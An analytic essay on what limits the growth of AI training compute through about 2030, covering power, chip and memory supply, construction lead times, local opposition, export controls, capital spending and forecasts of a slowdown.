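| Electricity at several linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. To estimate the power it would need, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but more efficient chips (a factor of 4), shorter numbers (2) and longer runs (3) would save a factor of 24:

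27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 megawatts, or about 6 gigawatts

So far, developers are ahead of this schedule. Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train in July 2025, and the target is 400 times that. If training compute grows threefold a year, a run would reach the target by the end of 2030. At the recent fivefold rate, it would do so in spring 2029.

Epoch AI expected electricity to become the tightest limit, followed by chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington policy institute CNAS, finds that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but that chips took its place in 2026. Epoch AI was less accurate about which part of chip production would fall short. It named memory and packaging and thought the supply of processed silicon wafers was unlikely to matter much, but wafers are now among the tightest constraints.

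### Electricity and grid connections

The study estimated that chips do 1.28 times as much work per watt each year, so a given supply of electricity can support more computing power. It projected that the power capacity of all US data centers would grow by about 15% a year. AI's power use could grow faster, because AI used only 3 of the roughly 40 gigawatts at the end of 2023. The study assumed that AI could use 30 gigawatts by 2030, an increase of 47% a year. Computing power could therefore grow 1.9-fold a year (1.47 × 1.28), before any gain from using shorter numbers in calculations.

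Companies have obtained power faster than that. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. If other companies need as much power per chip as OpenAI does, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 draw about 22 gigawatts. That is most of the study's 2030 estimate for the United States, though some of these chips are outside the country.

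Further expansion may be harder. In 2024, new power plants in the US waited an average of five years for a grid connection, transmission lines took about ten years, and a large transformer took up to two. Tomales Bay Capital's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investor's memo, puts the wait for transformers at more than 160 weeks. It also cites a forecast that the world's data center capacity will rise from 103 to 200 gigawatts by 2030, which is about 14% a year if the first figure is for 2025.

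A company can avoid some of the waiting by building its own gas or solar plant, which takes under two years. Epoch AI calculated that building and running new gas plants would add about 20% to the price of H100 chips, and perhaps 40% by 2030, because each dollar will buy more chips to power. Buyers who already pay Nvidia's prices can afford that. Newer forecasts of how much power the biggest projects will need are close to the old one. In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would draw 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. A later forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, gives 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest training run, according to the Longterm Wiki. The largest sites now approach one gigawatt, so the power of a single site or a network of sites would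 have to multiply by 1.4 to 2 each year to reach that range.

### Memory, packaging and wafers

An AI chip needs a processor cut from an advanced wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers.

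These shares matter because AI companies have grown partly by outbidding phone and computer makers for wafers, which they can do only until there are few wafers left to outbid them for. If AI's use of wafers doubled every year and total supply stayed the same, a share of 12% would reach 96% in three years. After that, AI's use of wafers could grow only as fast as factories increased their output.

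Packaging capacity has expanded fastest. TSMC's rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. It grew 2.6-fold in the first year and 1.9-fold in the second. CNAS cites a description of packaging as "tight but easing", although a shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

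The outlook for memory is worse. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more HBM leaves less memory for phones and laptops. Only three large manufacturers remain, and they cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. One analyst firm expected HBM output to grow 45% a year from 2023 to 2028. 鲍 reports in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”* that the chairman of SK Group, which owns the memory maker SK hynix, expects demand for AI chips to rise by 60% to 100% in 2027. Buyers typically get 60% to 70% of the memory they want.

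SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, and long-term contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026). Customers ask for more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory as it can ship (Nexithon Technologies, *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029*, 2026). The contracts are good evidence, but the requests are much weaker evidence because customers may ask for more than they need. After the pandemic, chip buyers placed the same order with several suppliers to make sure they got some chips, and manufacturers that mistook the total for real demand built too much. SK hynix, as a seller, also benefits from talk of a long shortage. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the risk of overcapacity later.

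TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Its lines for 3 nm chips ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and around 100% by the end of the year, and it postponed maintenance to keep machines running. In April 2026 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said supply would not meet demand until 2027. Rißka reports in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* that by June Wei was speaking of a shortage lasting years, and that most of Samsung's factories make memory and can't fill the gap.

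TSMC is expanding quickly. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five 2 nm factories were due to start ramping up in 2026, and TrendForce expects them to bring 2 nm output to nearly 100,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. 张's *台积电法说会* reports that TSMC's investment budget for 2026 is a record $60 billion to $64 billion, and analysts expect about $75 billion in 2027. But an additional 3 nm factory TSMC announced in October won't start production until the first half of 2028.

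From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's investment grew 15% a year and its wafer capacity only 8%. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that if investment grew 50% a year instead, capacity might grow 27%. If chips also got 36% faster each year without using more silicon, computing power would grow:

1.27 × 1.36 ≈ 1.7-fold a year

That is roughly how fast AI computing could grow once chipmakers can no longer divert wafers to it from other products. The current rate is 2.5-fold.

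### Why construction time slows growth

A gigawatt data center takes two years to build. Companies can build twenty at once, so the construction time doesn't by itself limit the growth rate, but it forces them to decide early how much to build. If demand triples every year, a company that starts a two-year project has to build for nine times today's demand. A new chip factory takes four to five years, and by then demand would be 81 to 243 times as high. Few boards would approve building for that much growth based on a trend line, so companies build less and wait to see how demand grows.

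Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that each tenfold increase in the value of a developer's computing power adds about a year of waiting, on average. A developer can rent $30 million worth almost immediately. But $3 billion worth requires a new data center, which takes one to two years to build, and $300 billion worth requires new chip factories. The value of OpenAI's computing power had been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI thought longer waits would delay this to about 2035, which corresponds to growth of only 1.5-fold a year.

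Builders can sometimes work much faster than average. Elon Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Since Colossus opened in August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Colossus 2 held the record in November 2026, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless a larger site opens first, the doubling time will lengthen to about 11 months, which would be an early sign of the predicted slowdown.

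### Local opposition and export controls

On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, Political Wire reported. These results can't be converted into a growth rate. A developer that one town rejects can try the next, so scattered opposition mostly causes delays and raises prices. Opposition would matter far more if whole states joined in, or if the towns that objected were the ones with spare grid capacity.

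Export controls affect where chips go more than how many are made, at least while factories are full. When uncertainty about the rules held up Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China in March 2026, Nvidia used the TSMC capacity for its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered. CNAS uses this case to argue for stricter controls, but the chips compete for the same capacity whether or not stricter controls are good policy. The effect on China's chip supply is much larger, because its companies then depend on what Chinese factories can make. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

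### How much more money there is

Capital spending by the large cloud companies has grown about 70% a year. Epoch AI projected $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027, and spending in the first quarter of 2026 was almost exactly on trend. Spending on this scale takes most of these companies' operating profits and equals almost 1% of the world's output.

That rate can't sustain the fastest developers' growth forever. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, partly because it took a rising share of the world's chips. If the whole industry had to grow that fast, spending would have to rise by a factor of 4 / 1.49, or 2.7, every year. It would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world now produces in a year.

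Growth would slow sharply even if nobody cut spending. The table starts with a training run that costs $500 million and is based on the assumption that each year a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before. The first row uses the recent trend in training costs.

| Yearly growth in cost per run | Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time (months) | Compute after four years | Cost after four years |
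|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 5.2-fold | 5.0 | 740-fold | $75 billion |
| 2-fold | 3.0-fold | 7.6 | 79-fold | $8 billion |
| 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 12.6 | 14-fold | $1.4 billion |
| None | 1.5-fold | 20.9 | 4.9-fold | $0.5 billion |

In the third row, the budget for a run still rises 30% a year, which would be fast growth in most industries. But after four years the largest run is about a fiftieth of the size it would have reached under the old trend. Price-performance might not hold steady either, because chip designers have less to spend on research when sales slow, and buyers pay more for the same chip during a shortage.

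### Forecasts of a slowdown

Several forecasters expect growth to slow between about 2027 and 2030. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would eventually be unable to grow faster than the industry. If the two started with 20% of the world's AI computing power, and their computing power grew fourfold a year while the world's total grew threefold, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only about as fast as chip production. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because even constant spending would keep adding chips for years.

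A more pessimistic forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth would then take until around 2050. The date is plausible if spending stops growing. Training compute has increased about 10,000-fold since 2020, and another 10,000-fold increase would take 23 years at 1.49-fold a year.

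*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI's abilities. In its model, an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If compute grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency and time horizons eventually do too. OpenAI projected that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than without the slowdown.

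By this rule, the slowdown in the third row of the table would lengthen the doubling time of METR's horizons from 3.6 months to almost nine. But the model leaves out any contribution from AI researchers, and its trend, a doubling every seven months, is already out of date. Horizons have since grown faster although the growth of training compute hasn't sped up, so the two aren't strictly proportional. The predicted delays are therefore probably too long, though a large slowdown in compute would very likely have some effect.

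Masayoshi Son expects AI to cost $5 trillion a year and need three terawatts of power by 2040, according to The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*. He speaks as an investor, since his company SoftBank was due to have put more than $60 billion into OpenAI by the end of 2026. He gave no calculation for the $5 trillion, and said only that it would be a small sum if AI earned 20% of the world's income.

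His two numbers imply very different growth rates. Power would have to grow 39% a year to go from 22 gigawatts to three terawatts in 15 years, and the total would be over six times the average output of all US power plants in 2023. Spending would have to grow only 13% a year to go from about $1 trillion in 2027 to $5 trillion in 2040. So even the industry's most enthusiastic investor is predicting, perhaps unintentionally, that spending will grow far more slowly than it does now.

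### How different trends end

Physical limits can usually be seen in advance, and more investment doesn't remove them. Clock speeds, for example, stopped rising because voltages could fall no further. Other physical limits are still far off, such as the limit that communication delays between data centers place on training. Light in an optical fiber takes about 55 milliseconds to go around an 11,000-kilometer loop connecting data centers across the US. If the sites need two such trips to combine their results for each update, a 300-day training run has time for about 240 million updates. Epoch AI calculated that, at 60 million tokens per update, this would allow a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times the size it thought feasible by 2030.

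Investment can fall within a single quarter and recover just as quickly. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already started the rush for AI chips. Two years later, SK hynix had an operating margin of 80%. If investors lose confidence in AI, spending may drop well below the trend and could later recover. Chips already bought would keep working in the meantime.

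Adoption usually slows gradually, as fewer people are left who haven't adopted. In the simplest model:

growth rate = r × (1 − s)

where r is the initial growth rate and s is the share of eventual users who have already joined. Suppose the number of users doubles every 12 months at first. When 10% have joined, the doubling time is 13.3 months, a change that is easy to miss in noisy data. At 50% it is two years, and at 90% it is ten. This is roughly the pattern analysts expect for connected devices, whose growth rate they see falling year by year. Heavier use can hide the slowdown for a while, as with coding agents, where each customer uses far more computing power than before.

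How long a trend has lasted is weak evidence that it will continue, though people often use it to defend forecasts. Exponential growth covers most of the distance to its limit in the last few doublings. A quantity that doubles every nine months and stands at an eighth of its limit will reach that limit in 27 months, whether it has been growing for five years or fifty. Clock speeds doubled every 2.2 years for two decades and then stopped within a few years. People also often predict the end of a trend too early, as experts did when they named dates for the end of transistor shrinking. It is more useful to ask what the growth has been drawing on and how much of that remains.

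### Signs that a limit has been reached

| Limit | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Companies report finished chips in storage because no site has power for them |
| Memory | Chip designers accept slower memory in order to get more of it |
| Packaging | Analysts cut forecasts of chip production although processors and memory are available |
| Factories | TSMC turns down orders from its largest customers |
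| Construction | The record for the largest site takes longer than seven months to double |
| Capital | Cloud companies cut budgets they have already announced |
| Local opposition | Developers abandon approved projects or move them to other states |
| Export controls | The gap between the largest Chinese and American sites widens |

Some of these signs have already appeared. Nvidia lowered the memory bandwidth of Vera Rubin by 13% so that more memory would qualify, according to Nexithon Technologies. CNAS cites reports that TSMC refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

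When growth in computing capacity slows, the rental price of chips helps show why. Rising rents mean that factories or power plants can't keep up with demand, while falling rents mean that buyers have lost interest or run out of money. In spring 2026, an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since, so supply was the limit at that time.
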